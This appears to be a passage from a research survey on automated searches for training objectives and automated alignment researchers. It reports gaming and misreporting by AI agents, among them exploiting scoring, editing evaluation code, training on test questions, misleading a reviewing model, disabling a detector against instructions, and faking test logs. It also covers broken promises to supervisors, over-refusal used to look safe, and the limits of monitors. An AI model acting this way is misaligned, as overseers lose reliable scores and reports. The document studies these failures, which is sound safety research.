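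The training data also differed between objectives. DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers labelled as rejected, while supervised fine-tuning and its KL version did not, so the fairest comparisons are between objectives that shared the same data. On mathematics, adding the KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning raised the share of successful attacks from 8.5 to 11.5 percent, and ORPO had a lower share than DPO (6.8 against 9.1 percent).

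The result for the KL penalty is surprising, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so it may have been too weak to help. The published formula also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward drift if training minimised that quantity. This is probably a misprint, because the KL version did very well when Vennemeyer and colleagues gave the models a personality test for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Supervised fine-tuning raised these traits the most, inoculation prompting raised them about as much, and ORPO and the KL version hardly changed them. The KL version was therefore the worst on refusals in mathematics but among the best on personality, so any claim that an objective is safe should specify the measure.

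ORPO's results also depend on the task. It was the safest objective for Llama on mathematics and the least safe for Falcon, which had to learn new refusals, whereas Llama had to keep old ones. ORPO may change behaviour slowly, which would help Llama keep its refusals but teach Falcon few new ones. Its accuracy in mathematics fits this explanation, since it reached 60.0 percent at the largest budget while inoculation prompting reached 73.5. If this explanation is right, a discovered objective that preserves refusals well might be a poor choice for teaching them.

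*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that agents kept most of their gains from safety training after further training for helpfulness, contrary to most earlier findings. But no order of training produced strategies that were both safe and helpful, even though the dataset contained such strategies. It is still unknown whether an objective other than DPO would have produced them.

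### Reinforcement learning in three environments

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so training cannot reinforce harmful behaviour that the model never tries. Earlier safety training might therefore protect it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this with GRPO on eleven chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward came from simulated users, half of whom were vulnerable to bad advice or flattery and tended to reward it. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat the vulnerable users than the others.

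Larger models did less harm as therapy chatbots (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more harm as general advisers (+0.81) and in political discussions (+0.72). When the researchers told the general adviser that it was a therapist, the positive correlation disappeared. When they also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed hints from the users' writing style, the correlation approached the therapy result.

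In the therapy environment, two models with 7 billion parameters but no instruction or safety training did about as much harm as the smallest chat models, so the protection seems to come from earlier training rather than size. Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. One chat model with 4 billion parameters showed no sign of the problem through the first half of training but ended up worse than two smaller models.

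This study varied only the environments and models, so it cannot show how another objective would behave. It does suggest examining how an update rule selects answers for training, because the protection depends on that selection. GRPO learned from all five answers to each prompt, while an earlier study with similar environments sampled 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and the ten worst.

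If 1 percent of a model's answers used a harmful strategy that users reward most, they would remain 1 percent of the training answers under GRPO, though each would get extra weight if it beat the other four in its group. Under the selective method, a batch of 160 would contain 1.6 of them on average. All would be among the ten best, so they would make up 16 percent of the positive examples. Eshuijs and colleagues expect methods that reach beyond a model's usual answers to offer less protection, but they trained only with GRPO. Some automated searches can rewrite how answers are filtered, and a search that rewards fast learning might well favour a filter that picks out rare successes.

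### One training run at several stages

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compares o3 checkpoints from a single run, which had different amounts of training under the same procedure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues had a language model write thousands of artificial memos, articles and transcripts. In one collection, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other collection swapped these preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each collection, and the difference in behaviour between the copies shows how much beliefs about the grader matter.

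In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but needed that tool to complete a coding task. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Copy that learned the grader rewards finished tasks | Copy that learned the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A test in which the model could falsify a report showed a similar pattern. The researchers also taught the checkpoints about harmless preferences in coding style. The grader's influence grew over the run, though the growth was weak or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. Results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little.

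The study had only one run, so it cannot show whether another update rule would have produced more or less of this behaviour. But it raises a problem for every other comparison of objectives. A reward-seeking model may do well on a safety test because it predicts that its output will be graded. If a discovered rule made models more reward-seeking, it could therefore score as safer on standard tests than the rule it replaced.

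The method of Højmark and colleagues could help here, since it works on any model that a developer can fine-tune, whether a person or an AI system wrote the objective. They checked it on models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

Checkpoints can also help developers find out what a reward encourages. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method in which a language model reads answers from successive checkpoints and proposes plain-English descriptions of what is changing. The method keeps the few descriptions that together best predict the reward. In a case study with an open-source reward model, the method revealed that the model being trained was also becoming more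 willing to discuss illegal acts.

The method would also work for a discovered version of GRPO, because it needs only checkpoints and an explicit reward. However, it looks for behaviour that explains the reward, so if a search had weakened the KL term and refusals had gradually disappeared as a result, it could easily miss the change.

### Changing the data and keeping the objective

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly kept the training method fixed and changed the data. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

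| Additional training data | Tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that avoid the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | – | 19% |

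All of these runs used supervised fine-tuning, so the differences come from the data. The last two rows differ only in whether Claude had revised the example answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The revision lowered the rate from 19 percent to about 1 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues mention that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. This supports the view that data matters more than the objective. But they give no figures, and in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so only the prompts were the same.

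They also found that the gains from better data lasted through a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are AI agents that look for ways to make another model safer. Anthropic did not test whether the agents' improvements survive training for other purposes.

These effects of data are larger than any difference between objectives in *Objective Matters*. On Falcon, though, the choice of loss moved the share of successful attacks from 33 percent to 0.06. Neither comparison shows which factor matters more, because the models and tests differ and the size of an effect depends on which options the researchers included. The eleven losses on Falcon span more than 33 points in safe answers to plain requests, but less than 5 if ORPO is excluded. Someone who had tested only the other ten would have concluded that the objective hardly matters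 and been wrong about ORPO. A developer who relies on published comparisons to judge a new discovered loss could make the same mistake.

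## Searches that optimise safety directly

An outer loop can also rank training algorithms by the safety of the models they produce, which the searches behind DiscoPOP, DiscoRL and POISE did not do. A candidate that leads to more lies or harmful answers then ranks lower.

In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, its automated alignment researchers (AARs) devised training methods for a safety purpose. These agents read the literature, write code, train models and learn from the resulting scores. They can change the training data as well as the loss and update rule, so their methods do not always include a discovered algorithm.

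### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become much more capable than people, developers may have to train them with human judgements that are often wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). A weak model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training data, and a strong model with 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

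The selection score was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher accuracy is 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student accuracy of 64.6 percent gives a PGR of 0.23, and a student accuracy of 79.4 percent gives 0.97.

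The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The 0.97 result was therefore selected using test scores, and some of it is probably luck.

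One of the more unusual methods, which scored 0.93, begins with ordinary training on the labels that seem most reliable. It then makes small random changes to the weights and moves towards the changes that make the model's judgements more confident and less dependent on the order in which the two answers appear. This second stage uses no labels, and a model that reversed all its judgements would do equally well on it, so the method works only if the first stage has already made the model right more often than wrong.

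Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that when the researchers moved the two best methods to other tasks, the best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

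They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production infrastructure. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect that they extracted the model's initial preferences too crudely, and they tried only one way of extracting them.

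PGR measures accuracy, so even a perfect score would not show that the strong model refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth. The study is about safety because of what the method might later be used for. It also shows how much a discovered method's main property can depend on the task. The second-best method improved performance on mathematics but worsened performance on code, although its form stayed the same and the researchers could retune its settings.

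### The search for fixes to ten failures

The other study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), measured unwanted behaviour directly. Its agents tried to fix ten failures, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). Each search targeted one failure in one open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

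Before each search, four agents surveyed published methods. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each AAR picked an idea and, before seeing any results, described the loss, data and settings in a short paper. A separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's answers. Approved code trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. An evaluator then scored the trained model, and the result went onto a leaderboard that all five AARs could read.

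Three to five benchmarks supplied the selection score for each failure. For every benchmark, the evaluator computed the share of the available improvement, or headroom, that the method had achieved:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The selection score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the n-th root of their product for n benchmarks. In this invented example, a method improves a model on three benchmarks.

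| Benchmark | Old score | New score | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The product is 0.05 and its cube root is 0.37, so the method closes 37 percent of the headroom. If benchmark B had stayed at 0.60, the geometric mean would have been zero, while an ordinary average would have been 0.35. An agent therefore can't score well by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another.

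A method also had to pass a capability check on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The evaluator disqualified a method if, on any of these tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the starting model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, the check detects only losses of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. All ten of the methods that Chen and colleagues selected lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. The first version of the study described the methods as preserving general capability, and the revised version describes them as "largely preserving" it.

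### Results by failure

The table gives the best result for each failure, as reported in the first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken opinion | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
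| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Power seeking | Does harm or acquires resources covertly for an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
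| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing the task | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |

The percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix, because the models and benchmarks differ. They are also somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of the methods scored in a search, typically about 150.

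Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, including by 67 percent to 10 on jailbreaks and by 26 to 12 on sycophancy. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from every failed attempt. The comparison therefore measures the value of cheap trial and error more than it measures who has better ideas. An AAR cost about $4 per hour and a human researcher $150.

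### Tests outside the search

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. This benchmark had to test the same kind of behaviour in a different setting. For example, the search for prompt injection used short text tasks, while the held-out test used an agent with tools. The method at the top of the leaderboard improved the held-out score for all ten failures.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen methods in two more ways. In one, they trained a larger model with each method, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original, and the improvement persisted. This is evidence about the method itself, because the method had to produce a second safe model from a different starting point. But one extra model per failure is far too few to establish a safety property of an algorithm, which requires tests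 across a range of models and seeds.

The last test was Petri, an automated audit. One copy of Claude invents a scenario and talks to the model for one, three or five turns, and another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods scored better than the starting models for almost every failure and length of conversation. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods lower on the leaderboard.

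| Petri score after three turns (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner was no better than a method from the middle of the ranking, and the lowest-ranked method made the model worse despite a selection score above zero. The improvement from 7.5 to 5.7 closes only about 28 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 1, compared with 82 percent on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the two measures agree much better, at 86 and 79 percent. A developer who saw only the benchmark scores would have expected both fixes to work about equally well.

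These tests are all proxies for how a model behaves in use. The study did not cover further reinforcement learning on other tasks, so developers who fix a model's sycophancy and then train it to write code would need to measure sycophancy again.

### Searching with a single benchmark

Using several benchmarks mattered a lot. When agents optimised for only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 71 percent of the headroom on that benchmark. It closed 2 percent on one of the two other benchmarks from the original search and left the model slightly worse on the other (−12 percent).

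A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised different benchmarks and together trained and scored 453 methods. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, but when Chen and colleagues tested each winning method on three measures that its team had not optimised, the average change was close to zero.

The experiment also showed how much excessive refusal can raise a model's score on a jailbreak benchmark. The safety tests on Falcon have the same weakness. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95 percent of the headroom, while those that passed closed 43 percent. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6 percent of harmless requests.

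### Objective or data

To test whether the objective or the data matters more for reducing sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. The table also gives the headroom closed on two of the three benchmarks, one about feedback on users' work and one about personal conflicts.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed | Feedback | Conflicts |
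|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any objective and any data | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning did poorly even when the agents could build any training data they liked, as long as they didn't use help from stronger models. Letting them add a KL term to the loss quadrupled the result. In one version of this term, a frozen copy of the model answers a question without the user's opinion, and the model in training learns to match the copy's probabilities when the opinion is included. The model therefore learns how likely each alternative should be, while ordinary fine-tuning gives it only one answer to imitate.

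The objective therefore seems to matter more than the data here, which counts against carry-over. Chen and colleagues ran each restricted search only once, and they mention that repeated searches can differ by more than the gaps they saw when they removed parts of the agents' setup. The evidence is still better than this suggests. The sycophancy searches in that comparison left the agents free to choose the objective, and each reached at least 17 percent after 150 methods, while the two limited to supervised fine-tuning had reached 3 and 6 percent.

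The size of the effect is less certain. One weak benchmark can sharply lower a geometric mean. The formula implies that the third benchmark moved by about 2 percent with fine-tuning on any data and by about 8 percent with no restrictions. With an ordinary average, the two searches would have closed about 13 and 36 percent of the gap, so the unrestricted search would be less than three times as good instead of almost six. Chen and colleagues also compared these searches only on the benchmarks that the agents optimised, without the held-out test or the audit.

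The last step in the table, from 18.7 to 26.4 percent, is also hard to attribute to the objective, because the change behind it could equally count as better data. In the unrestricted search, the agents mostly used the extra freedom to improve the frozen copy. They pushed its internal activity away from sycophancy, which changed the answers the model then learned from.

Deception under pressure is a counterexample, because the winning method used plain supervised fine-tuning on well-designed data. Gemma had learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but would continue a document that named Sydney without correcting it. The agents built pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, and trained the model to continue the true version and correct the false one. The only way to tell the two apart was to check the fact. For sycophancy, a similar problem, the improvement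 came from a new loss term.

### Mostly familiar methods

The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all ten searches, and few contained anything like a new loss function. Supervised fine-tuning was the main training method in 56 percent of them, preference losses such as DPO, IPO and ORPO in 28 percent, and self-distillation in 14 percent. Reinforcement learning was rare because it is too slow for a 30-minute run. Most methods also included something to protect the model's general abilities, usually a KL penalty or ordinary instruction data.

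Within each search, the agents tended to settle on the methods the literature favoured. In the power-seeking search, 95 percent of their methods used preference losses, and in the sycophancy search, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. One example in the blog version of the study is just DPO with β = 0.1, applied to pairs of responses to a user's objection, one in which the model keeps its answer and one in which it gives in.

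For methods like these, developers can draw on what is already known about the parts. One human researcher did this in a proposal on deception, which Chen and colleagues print. The proposal avoids preference losses because DPO had made models refuse less in experiments by Razin and colleagues. But developers can't tell how a combination will behave just from knowing its parts, and the agents' methods grew more complex during every search.

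Two further searches pushed the agents towards less familiar ideas. Another model rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100, and the agents could train only those rated above 60. The winners' ratings rose from about 40 to about 65. On power seeking, the novel winner matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was much safer in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, it beat the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely safer than the starting model. There was only one such search for each failure, so these results may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that a good selection score is a poor guide to how an unfamiliar method will behave elsewhere, even when the score measures safety.

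### When one fix worsens another failure

A search that measures only sycophancy can select a method that makes the model more deceptive. The main searches would not have detected this, because each targeted a single type of failure. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to answer consistently, a common remedy for sycophancy, reinforced the model's existing bad tendencies.

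They therefore ran two week-long searches that scored ten kinds of harm at once, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used Petri scores to select candidates. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one, and both models improved on all ten harms. Many candidates reduced one harm but increased another. In the search on the smaller model, 135 of 340 submissions made the model more willing to help with dangerous activities, though mostly by small amounts.

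The more serious conflict was with helpfulness. A submission for the smaller model scored 48 on the combined measure, more than twice the winner's 22, but was rejected because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed that check. The winner barely passed. Its over-refusal rating was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, but the check allowed it because the confidence interval started at 1.024. The winner probably refuses slightly too often. Any search with a pass mark will tend to produce winners near the limit, because the highest scores are found there.

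These searches used Petri scores to select candidates, so Petri could not also serve as a held-out test. The improvements may be partly specific to what Petri measures.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and an early version of Opus 4.8

The main searches used a strong model to improve much weaker ones, but developers who want AI systems to help align their successors need a model that can improve one more capable than itself. In a final trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some supervised training with alignment in mind but little of Anthropic's later alignment training.

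Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65 percent of the safety gap on a Petri audit of ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published recipes for open models have used from 300,000 to more than a million human or automated comparisons.

The comparison favours Sonnet 5's solution because the search selected for performance on the same audit that supplied the final score, while Anthropic trained the released model for many other purposes too. A model could match the released model on ten failures and still be much worse on an eleventh.

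The trial also provides little evidence about discovered algorithms, because Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and the loss and update rule were Anthropic's own. If anything, the result supports the view that data matters most, since new data alone came close to the released model's score. That is hard to reconcile with the sycophancy experiment, where data alone achieved almost nothing. However, the two experiments used different measures and models of very different sizes, and Opus may learn more from a good example than a model with 2 billion parameters can. How much the objective matters probably depends on the model, so it would be risky to settle the question with small ones.

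### Can benchmarks replace human judgement?

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research of this kind could leave people confident that a dangerous model is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A developer can't release a powerful model to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much that evidence proves. People make mistakes in these judgements too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers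 notice and leaves the others. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the tested model can see.

People can reach a wrong conclusion by combining results that are each correct. Suppose each of ten tests has a 50 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand. If there is a 10 percent chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes them all useless, all ten will miss it at least one time in ten. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share assumptions.

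In the first version of the August study, Chen and colleagues answer that their task is comparatively safe to automate, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revised version, they claim only that evaluations chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide this. They thank Bowkis for feedback and accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

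The reply is sound within limits, because a persuasive write-up can't change a bad method's score on a fixed benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues themselves place the April study at an early stage of automation, in which people choose the measure and agents optimise against it. The two sides disagree more about how far the approach can be extended than about these experiments.

But someone still has to make the difficult judgement, at an earlier point, that these benchmarks measure deception, and the audit suggests that they captured only part of it. The revised wording is also more accurate, because language models grade some of the benchmarks. In the main searches, Claude models surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted the audits and rated the conversations. If these models share a blind spot about what counts as deception, a method that exploits it could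 pass every stage. An audit by people or an unrelated model would be a simple way to check for this.

Good measures may also be harder to find for alignment than for ordinary capabilities. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the same institute's alignment team, suggests there may be too few tasks whose results researchers can observe safely. Chen and colleagues raise a related problem of speed. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and a search that has to wait that long for each score will test far fewer methods.

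## Searches that exploited their own scoring

Gaming means raising a selection score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It has happened in searches for training methods, including some with a safety purpose, and in searches for other code that use the same loop of proposing, running and scoring candidates.

### Automated alignment researchers

In the April 2026 study of weak teachers and strong students, Wen and colleagues tried hard to build datasets that agents could not exploit. On the coding task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. The agents still found ways to score well that did not involve learning from a weak teacher.

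Some of these were shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, the agents grouped the programs by the language model that had written them, and some groups contained more correct programs than others. The agents also ran the programs to check whether the code worked, which made both the teacher and the student irrelevant.

Other exploits used the scoring itself. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one. They also inferred a few of the test answers from the scores they got back. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

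Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on test problems chosen to be unlike the training problems, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. A conventional held-out test would have missed these methods. The researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

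In the August study of ten alignment failures, the agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. After each search, a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues report confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). Some attempts fell into more than one category. In 26, the agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal.

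Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. None became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimized harder for its score might also tamper with the scoring or overfit the held-out data.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one GPU to train a small base model for a single benchmark, with internet access and a free choice of method. The rules prohibited training on the test data and submitting a different model.

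In early trials, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished chat model instead of training the base model. The researchers rewrote the instructions and added a language model to check each run for cheating. A run flagged for cheating gets the untrained model's score.

In a later round with more agents, the judge raised 23 flags against five of them. Most commonly, an agent had loaded the benchmark's own questions and trained on them. Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model after its own training attempts had failed, and acknowledged this in a code comment. Other cases may have been mistakes, which inflate the score just as much as deliberate cheating does. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on one benchmark's test questions, which the publisher had stored under the name "train".

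Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest overall score, 23.2 percent, and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding exploits, but their results support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came a close second with 21.6 percent and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 both broke the rules and scored only about 10 percent.

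### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer searches for faster kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. It ranked kernels by speed, as long as their output matched the standard code's. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that some kernels were up to 381 times as fast as the standard version.

People outside the company found that some of these results were false. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement that Hackster printed in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company warned that such searches "can also find ways to trick the verification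 sandbox".

The company's researchers later published a revised system and a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran the system on 200 tasks from an existing public benchmark and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49 times. The new benchmark tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states, and it also covers the backward pass, which computes how to change a model's weights.

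*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) re-examined the original kernels for 59 tasks. For each task, a language model reviewed the kernels from fastest to slowest until it accepted one. It accepted a kernel for 52 of the tasks, and these kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as the standard code.

That study also measured gaming in its own searches. In one setup, the average speedup was 2.85 with the checks for illegitimate kernels and would have been 5.34 without them. Once an agent found an exploit, its later attempts tended to include it too. Telling a weaker model not to game the score didn't reliably help. Gamed attempts fell in two of four setups and rose in the other two, and the total rose from 97 to 126.

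A faulty kernel can change the training algorithm as well as exaggerate a speedup. Some of the gamed kernels skipped a step such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A developer using one of these kernels would not know that the algorithm had changed, and any safety results for the intended algorithm might not apply.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI developed with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, rewrites a programming agent's code to improve the agent's performance. It changes only the harness around a language model, so it does not search for training algorithms. But in one experiment, the score it used to select agents measured a form of honesty.

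The agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which it wrote a fake log of successful software tests and later relied on that log as evidence that its code worked. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the system search for a fix, scoring each version of the agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided such false claims.

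One version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the code, but it had disabled the detector, against explicit instructions, and had not solved the problem. The second-best version scored 1.67 and had made real progress. A developer who chose by score alone would have picked the version that disabled the detector.

The researchers noticed the gaming because the system records every change. They had hidden the scoring code from the agent while it modified itself. This did not prevent gaming, but gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible.

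### When the trained model does the gaming

In these cases, the search system gamed the score. A search can also follow the rules and still find an algorithm that trains models to game it. This happened in the August study's week-long search on a model with 72 billion parameters. Twelve rejected submissions had better safety scores than the winner, but their models had learned to look safe by refusing requests, including too many harmless ones. The four models with the highest safety scores had also become significantly worse at school mathematics.

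The two problems call for different checks. Reading the searcher's code and logs can reveal that it trained on test questions or picked a lucky seed, but may not reveal that a loss proposed without cheating teaches a model to refuse everything or to produce whatever its grader scores highly. To find that out, developers have to test the trained model on something the selection score left out, such as harmless requests. The problems can also occur together. Chen and colleagues gave their monitor a list of offences that includes training a model to write text that manipulates an AI judge.

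A search agent that games its score may not harm the trained model. For example, if the agent repeats an ordinary DPO run until it gets a lucky score, the result is an ordinary DPO model. But the score becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a method can now score well without being effective.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 methods for reducing deception, of which 100 work. If 80 of those 100 score above the pass mark, and 5 percent of the other 900 pass by luck (45 methods), a passing method has a 64 percent chance of working (80 out of 125). Now suppose the agent games the score for a fifth of the methods that do not work, and all of these pass. Undeserved passes rise from 45 to 216 (180 gamed and 36 by luck), and the chance that a passing method works falls to 27 percent. Even if every gamed method leaves the model unchanged, a developer who trusts the score could release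 a model that still deceives people.

A developer who cannot tell which scores the agent gamed also has reason to doubt the methods it developed honestly. Catching most of the gaming therefore makes the remaining scores more informative, even if the methods excluded for gaming were harmless.

### The best of 150 scores

Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats, as happened with the winners in the August study.

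Suppose 150 methods all close exactly 20 percent of the headroom, but the measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points because of random seeds and the choice of test questions. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 150 will on average be about 2.65 standard deviations too high. The winner's expected score is therefore

20 + 2.65 × 5 ≈ 33

The method appears to be 13 points better than the others, but it is exactly as good as they are. If the developer trains and tests it again, its expected score is 20.

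In practice some methods really are better, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the methods' true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation t, and the noise has standard deviation e, the expected inflation is

2.65 × e² / √(t² + e²)

The table gives the results for an average true value of 20 percent.

| Spread of true values (t) | Noise (e) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Inflation |
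|---|---|---|---|---|
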